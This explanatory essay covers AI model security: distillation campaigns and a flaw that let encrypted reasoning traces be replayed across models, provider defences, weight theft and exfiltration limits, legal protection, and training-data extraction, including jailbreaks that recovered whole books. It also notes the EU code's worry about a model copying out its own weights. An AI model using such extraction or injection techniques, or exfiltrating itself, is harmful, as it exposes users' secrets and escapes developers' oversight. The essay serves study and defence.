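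Providers have to look for patterns across accounts, because a single request for an expert analysis with complete reasoning is harmless. Tens of thousands of variations on it, from hundreds of accounts, suggest somebody is building a training set. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. OpenAI now acts against whole groups of accounts, from thousands to tens of thousands of them a week.

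### How hidden reasoning leaked

Leaving reasoning traces out of the answer is not enough to hide them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a design flaw shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

To continue a task, a model needs its earlier reasoning. To avoid storing that reasoning, the providers encrypted it and sent the encrypted block to the customer's software. The software sent the block back with the next message, and the provider decrypted it for the model. The customer couldn't read the block, and couldn't alter it without the provider noticing.

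The encryption was sound, but the providers checked only whether a block was genuine, not whether it belonged to the current conversation, customer or model. Panfilov and colleagues found in their tests that a block from one conversation also worked in other conversations, for other customers and, in most cases, with other models from the same provider. They concluded that each provider was probably using one key for everything.

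This flexibility let customers shorten a conversation or switch to a cheaper model halfway through without losing the reasoning. But it also made the whole range only as secure as its weakest model. A provider trains its best model hard not to reveal its reasoning, but a smaller model often gets less of this training, so an attacker could use it to reveal what the stronger model had written without having to trick the stronger model.

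Panfilov and colleagues checked whether the recovered text was real by comparing its length, on 120 programming problems, with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The two were close in most cases. This is good evidence that the researchers recovered most of the reasoning, though a matching length can't prove that every word was right.

The flaw also exposed other people's secrets. Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI assistants, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks from public repositories and decoded them. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. That is only about one credential for every 1,700 blocks, but a program can search them all.

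Some people had removed private details from their logs before publishing them but missed the copies inside the encrypted reasoning blocks, which they couldn't read. An engineer at the delivery firm could make the same mistake when posting a log to ask for help with a bug. The visible text might contain no customer data while the encrypted reasoning still contains a customer's door code.

The same flaw caused two other problems. A model sometimes worked through dangerous information in its reasoning before refusing to give it in the answer, so extracting the reasoning got around the refusal. An attacker could also hide a prompt injection inside an encrypted block, where a person reading the log would never see it.

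Somebody else was already using the flaw, or one very like it, before Panfilov and colleagues published their paper in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July, about a month earlier. One of the methods OpenAI saw involved moving encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another.

The researchers had warned the providers in July. After the providers responded, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. OpenAI fixed the flaw that let someone holding another customer's block recover its contents, and with GPT-6.2 it tied each block to the conversation that produced it. It also stopped older models with weaker protection from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic could evidently restrict blocks before the warning, because blocks from its Fable 5 model already didn't work with the other Claude models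 the researchers tested.

### What the new defences achieve and what they cost

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company had restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier to detect extraction attempts, and banned or capped the usage of persistent offenders. It also charges for some blocked requests, so that failed attempts cost the attacker money.

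OpenAI trained its models to recognise extraction attempts, using attacks that had worked before, and added classifiers for inputs and outputs. The output classifiers also check the text that a model passes to software tools, since a model could leak its reasoning there without putting any of it in the answer. OpenAI published results in November from tests with six automated attackers that adjusted their methods as they went. The average success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

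The companies measured these results themselves. Anthropic's figure depends on how much extraction it can detect, so if some distillers have found a method it doesn't recognise, the true reduction is smaller. OpenAI's figures compare a new model with new safeguards to an older model with its original ones, so they don't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the model. OpenAI also used programs as attackers, and in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people found attacks on language models that automated searches had missed.

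A low success rate also matters less to a distiller who can make millions of attempts. Suppose the distiller wants 5,000 traces, the number of answers the Shanghai researchers took from o1. If each attempt succeeds independently at the rate OpenAI measured, this takes about 9,300 attempts at 54.0%, but 2.5 million at 0.2%. Targeting the current request's reasoning, at 0.9%, would take about 560,000. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges, more than any of these totals, to Moonshot alone. The distiller would also have to keep enough accounts open to make the attempts, so the defence relies on the provider noticing the pattern and banning those accounts.

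These defences also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. For an assistant that receives 20,000 messages a day, this could mean up to 20 wrongly blocked messages, and the firm running it might have to pay for some of them. A tutoring company whose product asks the model to show every step of its working would probably see more of these errors than a delivery firm. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's document gives no such error rate.

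Tying the reasoning to a conversation creates work for developers. Suppose the delivery firm's software saves money by cutting old order notes out of long conversations. When an earlier part of a conversation changes, GPT-6.2's system discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to think again, which takes longer and costs more, and the answer may be worse. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the conversation, or by using an OpenAI tool that shortens it without losing the later reasoning.

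Hidden reasoning also makes an AI agent harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to follow what an agent is doing. He accepts that it isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. This is a serious objection, since a firm can only prevent damage if someone notices the problem in time, and a summary may leave out the sentence that would have alerted them. The provider can still read the full traces, but it doesn't know the delivery firm's business and may not recognise a bad decision about where to leave a robot.

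### Making the text harder to learn from

Another approach is to let customers see the traces but make them poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* changes how the teacher picks each token. Normally the teacher picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) adds a second term:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \lambda\big(\ell(\theta_S^{+}) - \ell(\theta_S)\big)\Big)$$

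Here *θ*<sub>T</sub> are the teacher's weights, *τ* controls how random its choices are, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The function *ℓ* is a student's loss on the task the provider wants to protect. The difference between *ℓ*(*θ*<sub>S</sub><sup>+</sup>) and *ℓ*(*θ*<sub>S</sub>) is how much worse the student would get at that task after learning from the token, and *λ* controls how much weight this difference gets.

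Suppose the teacher chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Training on the first would leave the student's loss unchanged, and training on the second would raise it by 0.5. With *τ* = 1 and *λ* = 2, the first token keeps its weight of 0.6, while the second token's weight rises to 0.4 × *e*<sup>1</sup> = 1.09. The teacher then picks the second token 64% of the time instead of 40%. Over a whole trace, many such choices produce text that still leads the teacher to a good answer but makes a student trained on it perform worse.

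In tests on maths problems, *Antidistillation Sampling* made students less accurate than ordinary sampling did when the teacher was equally accurate with either method. In a talk about the method, one of its inventors described a case in which the teacher solved 80% of the problems and students trained on its traces fell from 62% accuracy to about 45%.

That is a sizeable loss, but a student at 45% has still learned something. The traces also contained strange passages, such as fragments of computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. A distiller could filter these out, and the speaker expected people to find ways around the method. Honest customers who read the traces to check the model's work would have to put up with these passages too. The provider also doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it has to calculate the extra term for a model it chooses and hope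 the effect carries over to the attacker's.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead changes the trace after the teacher has written it. Since the teacher has already finished its reasoning, the rewriting needn't affect the answer. But customers would then not see the model's actual reasoning, which defeats the purpose of showing it for supervision. Both methods will need testing against attackers who know about them and clean the traces before training.

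### Whether copies lose their safeguards

The companies' main safety argument is that a student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, makes the same argument but says only that copying doesn't "necessarily" reproduce the safety measures.

Some safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Classifiers that check a provider's traffic are separate programs, so a student trained on the teacher's text gets no copy of them. Refusals are part of the teacher's behaviour, so a student could learn them in principle. But a distiller who wants coding skills will collect successful answers to coding questions, and these contain few refusals.

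An experiment on a different kind of refusal fits this explanation. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used a DeepSeek model to teach other models financial reasoning. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched questions. The students got better at finance but were no more censored than before training. The researchers work for a company that sells models, and they tested political censorship, not refusals to help with weapons or hacking. Still, the result suggests that a student doesn't pick up its teacher's restrictions from training on an unrelated subject.

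The developer of a student model has to add its own safeguards, as it would for a model trained in any other way, so distillation doesn't remove safeguards the student would otherwise have had. The extra danger depends on how much ability distillation gives a model whose developer takes few precautions.

There is little agreement on how much distillation helps. Anthropic says the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, took cyber capabilities from American models to build its open-weight model GLM-5.3, and a US body that assesses AI models judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap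 with American ones. But distillation doesn't transfer every ability, and the developer of the student model still needs a lot of computing power.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose lasting restrictions. OpenAI's study did not measure this, because both of the student models it compared had learned from the teacher. It measured only how much the exact traces added.

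### Conversations that a distiller can buy

All the defences at the interface depend on the distiller having to query the model. A distiller can avoid querying it by obtaining conversations that other people have already had with it. Panfilov and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of encrypted blocks in public logs, and the readable parts of those logs are also training material. A service that resells access to a model could keep and sell every question and answer that passes through it. The buyer would never open an account with the model's provider, and the original requests would look ordinary because they came from ordinary customers.

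Classifiers can't find anything wrong with such requests, and account limits don't apply to the buyer. The new protections for reasoning help a little, since old encrypted blocks should now be useless to buyers, but the answers and summaries remain readable. Companies that disclose campaigns count requests on their own systems, so their figures don't measure the size of any trade in logs.

A provider can try to control who resells access. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised on 20 November, require services that connect third parties directly to its models to get approval first. A company that only builds a model into its own product, as the delivery firm does, doesn't need approval. But resellers that already use false names are unlikely to apply, and a provider can't recall logs somebody has already sold.

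### Whether the accusers did the same

Critics reply that the companies making these complaints built their own models on other people's work, including vast amounts of web text, mostly used without permission. The Decoder introduces Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft with the words "yes, you read that right".

AI companies also distil one another's models. *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter whose author helped build the open Olmo models, calls distillation an industry standard and distilling closed models a grey area. The Olmo models were distilled from a mixture of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were distilled in large part from Chinese ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered that AI companies generally do this. Meta's chief executive,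 Mark Zuckerberg, has publicly defended distillation as important to open-source AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that copying from a competitor's answers is wrong in itself. But they don't excuse using false identities and stolen payment cards. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* lists both among Anthropic's allegations and rightly treats them as separate from the training technique. These reasons also don't make a distilled model less dangerous if its developer leaves out the safeguards.

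The accusers' interests are a reason to treat their evidence with caution. OpenAI wants legislation that would let the US government sanction foreign companies for distillation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic support export controls on the chips their Chinese rivals need. They may be right about the danger, but they would gain commercially from those measures, and so far the public has mostly had to rely on their account of what happened.

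## Theft of model weights and legal protection of models

Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model, whereas distillation produces a student model with some of the original's abilities. The thief can train away the model's refusals and run it on private computers, where the developer can't see requests, filter answers or cut off access. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it can shut down its own service but can't withdraw the stolen copy.

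Stealing a model can be far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

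Some developers' safety claims depend on preventing weight theft. According to ailabwatch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four large developers have said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. The developers rely on safeguards at the interface to block such requests, which only works if extremists can't get the weights.

### How a thief could reach the weights

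RAND interviewed 32 experts, many of them from AI companies and national security agencies, and listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. Some are ordinary, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Others include bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with weapons. The list also includes extracting or distilling the model through its query interface.

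Good protection against one kind of attack does little against another. A firewall, for example, doesn't stop a bribed technician who already has access. Attackers can also get in through old flaws. RAND describes how a breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

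By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. The second was a Mistral model, which an employee of a customer with early access leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because people outside the company already had copies.

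The delivery firm has the same problem, since all 1,000 of its robots carry the classifier's weights. It can encrypt the weights and keep the key in a security chip, but a skilled attacker who steals a robot has plenty of time to attack the chip.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

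| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people |
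| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says the levels are not a formal standard, so a company that claims SL3 is mostly giving its own opinion.

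The EU doesn't require a particular RAND level. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk can meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Signatories decide which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. That is close to SL3, but the code doesn't specify how capable the attackers are, and it cites RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance. *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy for developers, sets SL3 as the minimum.

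Developers' statements are hard to compare. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits to at least its own "ASL-3" protections, which include security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that the policy also recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. This recommendation does not imply that Anthropic has reached SL4.

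ailabwatch reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which the blog found credible, and that xAI claimed to be secure against motivated attackers not backed by a state, which it found very implausible. Both claims predate the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April.

Outsiders can do little to check such claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Anthropic removes some details from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. This is sensible, but an auditor would need those details to judge the security.

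### Limiting outgoing traffic

The weights of a frontier model are unusually large for a secret, and RAND says they can reach terabytes. A developer can use this by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. Sending *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A thief could start on Saturday morning and finish before anyone returned to work on Monday. At 1 Mbit/s it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

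Text needs so little bandwidth that customers might not notice the limit. If a token takes four bytes, 1 Mbit/s is enough for about 31,000 tokens a second, or roughly a hundred 300-token answers.

A popular service, however, needs more outgoing bandwidth. If it writes three million tokens a second, its servers together must be able to send almost 100 Mbit/s. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different part of the weights from each, and the theft would again take about a day. The thief would have to displace most of the customers' answers, which somebody should notice.

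A thief can also compress the weights. Storing each one with a quarter of the usual number of bits makes the model slightly worse but cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 23. A limit of this kind gives small models almost no protection. If the robot's classifier takes up 100 megabytes, a thief can copy it out in 13 minutes at 1 Mbit/s.

RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation suggests that which view is right depends on the size of the model and how much text the service has to send.

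### Encryption in use and two-person access

Developers can fairly easily encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy them from its memory.

Confidential computing closes this gap with hardware that keeps memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside a protected area of the chip. To get the key that decrypts the weights, the chip has to prove which software it is running, which is called attestation. A separate key server checks the proof and sends the key only if the software is on an approved list. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The EU code calls for confidential computing "as appropriate".

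Approved software can still contain a flaw that lets an attacker send out the weights, so the developer also needs the traffic limit. That limit should be built into hardware, because an attacker who takes over a server could switch off a limit that exists only in software. Staff must still be able to change the limit and the list of approved software for repairs and updates. Two-person access prevents a single employee, or a thief with one stolen password, from making these changes.

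### What insiders can still do

Two employees can work together to steal the weights, or one can approve a colleague's request without reading it. An engineer who writes the approved software can hide a flaw that a reviewer misses. An insider can also wait until the company has to move the weights in bulk, for example to a new data centre. A terabyte fits on a memory card, so limits on network traffic won't stop someone who can plug one in.

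RAND recommends letting fewer people handle the weights, but its experts disagreed about how few. Some said the weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unrealistic. Restricted software makes the choice easier because it lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

An insider can also leave with knowledge instead of files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation can pass on some of the methods that improve a model. A competitor would still have to train its own model, but could do so with less trial and error.

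The EU code counts the model itself as a possible insider threat. It asks signatories to guard against a model copying its own weights to an outside system, and suggests running models in sandboxes, which are environments with restricted access to other systems.

### What the law protects

Trade secret law fits model weights best. It protects commercially valuable information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Good security therefore also strengthens the owner's legal claim, and a firm that left its weights on an open server could lose both the weights and the claim.

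The law often allows reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not an improper way to acquire a secret. EU law lets people study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A competitor who buys one of the firm's robots second-hand and reads the classifier from its chip may therefore be in a much better legal position than one who bribes an engineer for the same file. The firm can forbid reverse engineering in its contracts, but the second-hand buyer may never have signed one.

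Copyright is less promising. It can protect the software around a model, but whether it protects the weights is unsettled, because a training program calculates them and US copyright law requires a human author. The same rule limits protection for a model's answers. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, argues that giving AI companies copyright in these answers would let them control how people use text the companies didn't write.

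Contract terms can forbid customers from training rival models on a model's answers. The terms bind only those who accepted them, so they don't help against someone who buys conversation logs from a customer. A company that used false names to open its accounts is also difficult to sue.

Computer-misuse law clearly covers breaking into a server to copy weights, but it is harder to apply to distillers, who log in through the ordinary interface. Sokhansanj explains that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaching a website's terms does not usually violate the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Using false accounts or someone else's credentials to get around a ban might violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used other people's details to get protected records from a public website.

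### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation "theft" because the distiller never takes the weights or source code, and receives the kind of answers any customer could get. He argues that if every breach of a provider's terms were theft, the word would have no clear limit. He thinks the law should focus on fraudulent access instead.

He makes an exception for hidden information such as complete reasoning traces, where a trade secret claim would be stronger. In July 2026 he wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining them. That is out of date, because Panfilov and colleagues recovered such traces in August, and Anthropic's October announcement implies that distillers had been getting some too. A court would still have to decide whether the providers made reasonable efforts to protect reasoning they sent to customers in encrypted form.

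*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes the opposing view and treats unauthorised distillation for a foreign adversary as a national security threat. Developers spend heavily on protecting their weights, but distillers get around that protection without accessing the weights. CNAS argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much work into distillation if it didn't benefit them.

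CNAS supports this with an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of these would exceed, "by orders of magnitude", the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, but by its own figures, a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek's share was also far smaller than a third, because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it, or about 1% of the total. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used to train R1.

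Sokhansanj uses the same disclosure to argue the opposite, since DeepSeek is among China's most powerful developers even though it made far fewer requests than the other two companies. CNAS accepts that nobody can directly measure how much distillation contributes, because this would mean training the same model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

"Theft" is a fair word for taking weights from a guarded server. Applied to most distillation, it suggests that companies own their models' answers, which the law so far doesn't support. "Fraud" more accurately describes the use of false accounts, and it is serious enough to justify prosecution.

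### US bills and executive measures

The White House issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly by entities based in China. The White House promises to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would require the State Department to regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions blocking their assets and require officials to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.

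Being on that list might not stop a company from querying American models. CNAS says the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat access to a model over the internet as an export it can control. A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would let the department control such access. Neither bill had become law when CNAS published its paper on 2 June. CNAS also wants the president to declare a national emergency over distillation and use emergency powers to ban American companies from serving designated foreign firms.

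Sokhansanj prefers narrower measures. One, which CNAS also supports, is for the government to clarify what information companies may share with each other. If providers shared information, they could more easily catch a distiller who spreads requests across several of them, but they worry that sharing it could breach competition law. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions may be useful but doubts that they would stop distillation.

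### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their weights, so protecting them against theft is pointless. Publishing weights benefits businesses that use the models. If the delivery firm ran an open-weight assistant on its own servers, its customers' addresses would never go to a model supplier, and nobody could replace the model before the firm had repeated its security tests. Researchers can also check an extraction method, such as Carlini and colleagues', against a public model's actual weights. Sokhansanj adds that open models help prevent a few companies with the most computing power from dominating AI.

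Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would get, and the developer can't take them back. This matters little for a model that classifies parcels, but a great deal for one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. RAND says the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it, and doesn't oppose publication in general.

Supporters can answer that publishing a model adds little risk if a better one is already available to download. On this reasoning, the EU code exempts a model from its security commitments if it is less capable than at least one public model. When one developer publishes a very capable model, the commitments can therefore stop applying to every weaker model, including those whose makers would have kept their weights secret.

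## Extracting training data from a model

A developer who publishes a model's weights also publishes any training data the model has memorised. Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully solve this, because the same data can appear in the model's answers. Suppose the delivery firm trains its assistant on two years of customer messages, and one of them contains the code to a customer's front door. The firm needs to know whether a stranger could get that code out of the assistant.

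### Why models memorise

Training pushes a language model to give a high probability to each next token in its training data. General patterns are enough to predict most text. A model can predict that "leave the parcel behind the" continues with "gate" without having seen that message. A random four-digit code follows no pattern, so the model has a one in 10,000 chance of predicting it correctly unless it has stored the code.

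Feldman argued in 2020 that classifiers need some memorisation to handle rare cases. If only one training photograph shows a child in a dinosaur costume, the robot's classifier may have to memorise that photograph to recognise the next child dressed that way.

Models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often models reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training passage when given its beginning. The model Comma did so 0.9% of the time for passages that appeared once in its training data and 48.5% of the time for those that appeared at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%, so repetition is not the only factor.

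Larger models usually memorise more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised most of one book of essays, while the 8-billion-parameter version had memorised much less of it.

### Three ways to learn about training data

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists membership inference, model inversion and data extraction as separate attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and works out whether it was in the training data. This alone can cause harm. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with an addiction, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person has an addiction.

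Model inversion reconstructs features typical of a class. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes it to raise the model's confidence in a label such as "kerb". The result resembles kerbs in general and reveals little about any one training photograph. But if the robot used face recognition to open its lid, with a class for each customer, an image reconstructed from one class could resemble that customer's face. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces this way from a small face-recognition model in 2015.

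In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets the model to output training text word for word. A stranger could obtain the door code this way.

### Testing whether a record was used

The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, is a strong form of membership inference. To test whether a photograph of a neighbour's doorstep was in the training set, the attacker goes through four steps:

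1. Train many models similar to the target, half of them with the photograph and half without it.
2. Note the probability *p* that each model gives to the photograph's correct label, and convert it into a score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with the photograph, and another to the rest.
4. Calculate the target's score *s* and compare how well the two distributions explain it.

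The comparison is the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose models trained with the photograph score 6 on it on average, and models trained without it score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores 5.5, that score is *e*³, or about 20, times as likely if the photograph was in its training data. An attacker who started out 50% sure that the firm had used the photograph can now be 95% sure. The test compares models on the same photograph, so a high score doesn't count as evidence of training if every model scores highly on that image.

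Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. Training many copies of a frontier model would be far too expensive, so most researchers have used weaker tests that need only the target model. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that these tests did barely better than guessing in most settings. Some earlier tests seemed to work, but they compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so they may only have detected the difference in date. Membership is also hard to define for text, because a news story outside the training data may be almost identical to one in it. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack on language models small enough to retrain many times. The attack did better than guessing, but its success was limited in realistic conditions.

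Researchers also dispute when reproduced text proves memorisation, because a good model can sometimes produce a phrase that was not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing each passage with similar passages that were not in the training data. Suppose a model gives a passage a higher probability than all but 4 of 999 such passages. If the passage were also absent from the training data, it would have only a 0.5% chance of ranking that high. The method works only if the tested and comparison passages are alike in other ways, including date.

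The model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token continuations of Wikipedia articles it had not seen in training about 24% as often as continuations of articles it was trained on, so short matches are weak evidence of memorization.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from OpenAI's large language model GPT-2. They generated 600,000 samples, used simple membership tests to select 1,800, and found that 604 contained memorised training text. Some of this text included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document.

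ChatGPT was harder to attack in this way because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation rather than continue text. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it stop responding conversationally and output training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text from the web.

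Later work measured how much of a particular book a model had memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved a 100-token window through each book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would reproduce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token, so if each were 90%, the result would be about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached that level.

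Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of the sequences sampled from Books3, but it had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the novel's first few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. A model with a low average rate can therefore still contain nearly complete copies of a few popular works.

Counting only exact matches can also understate the risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage from *Orlando*. Llama 2 70B had a less than 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly, but about a 41% chance of producing a version within five small edits.

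Commercial models have safeguards that downloaded ones lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
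|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking. The book is also an extreme case, since most of the experiments recovered at most 10% of a book. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

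Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full passages. When given summaries of other authors' books, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced about 7% on average. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that training on real novels reactivated text the models already held.

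Those percentages include every match of at least five words. In the tests on other authors, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, which a model might sometimes produce by chance. Only about 6% were in runs of 50 or more words, but these are hard to explain without memorisation. Runs of that length covered 69% of *Coraline*, a children's novel.

### What developers and courts have said

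Ahmed and colleagues warned the four developers in September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. When the 90-day notice period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (quoted by Liu and colleagues). Google made a similar claim that year.

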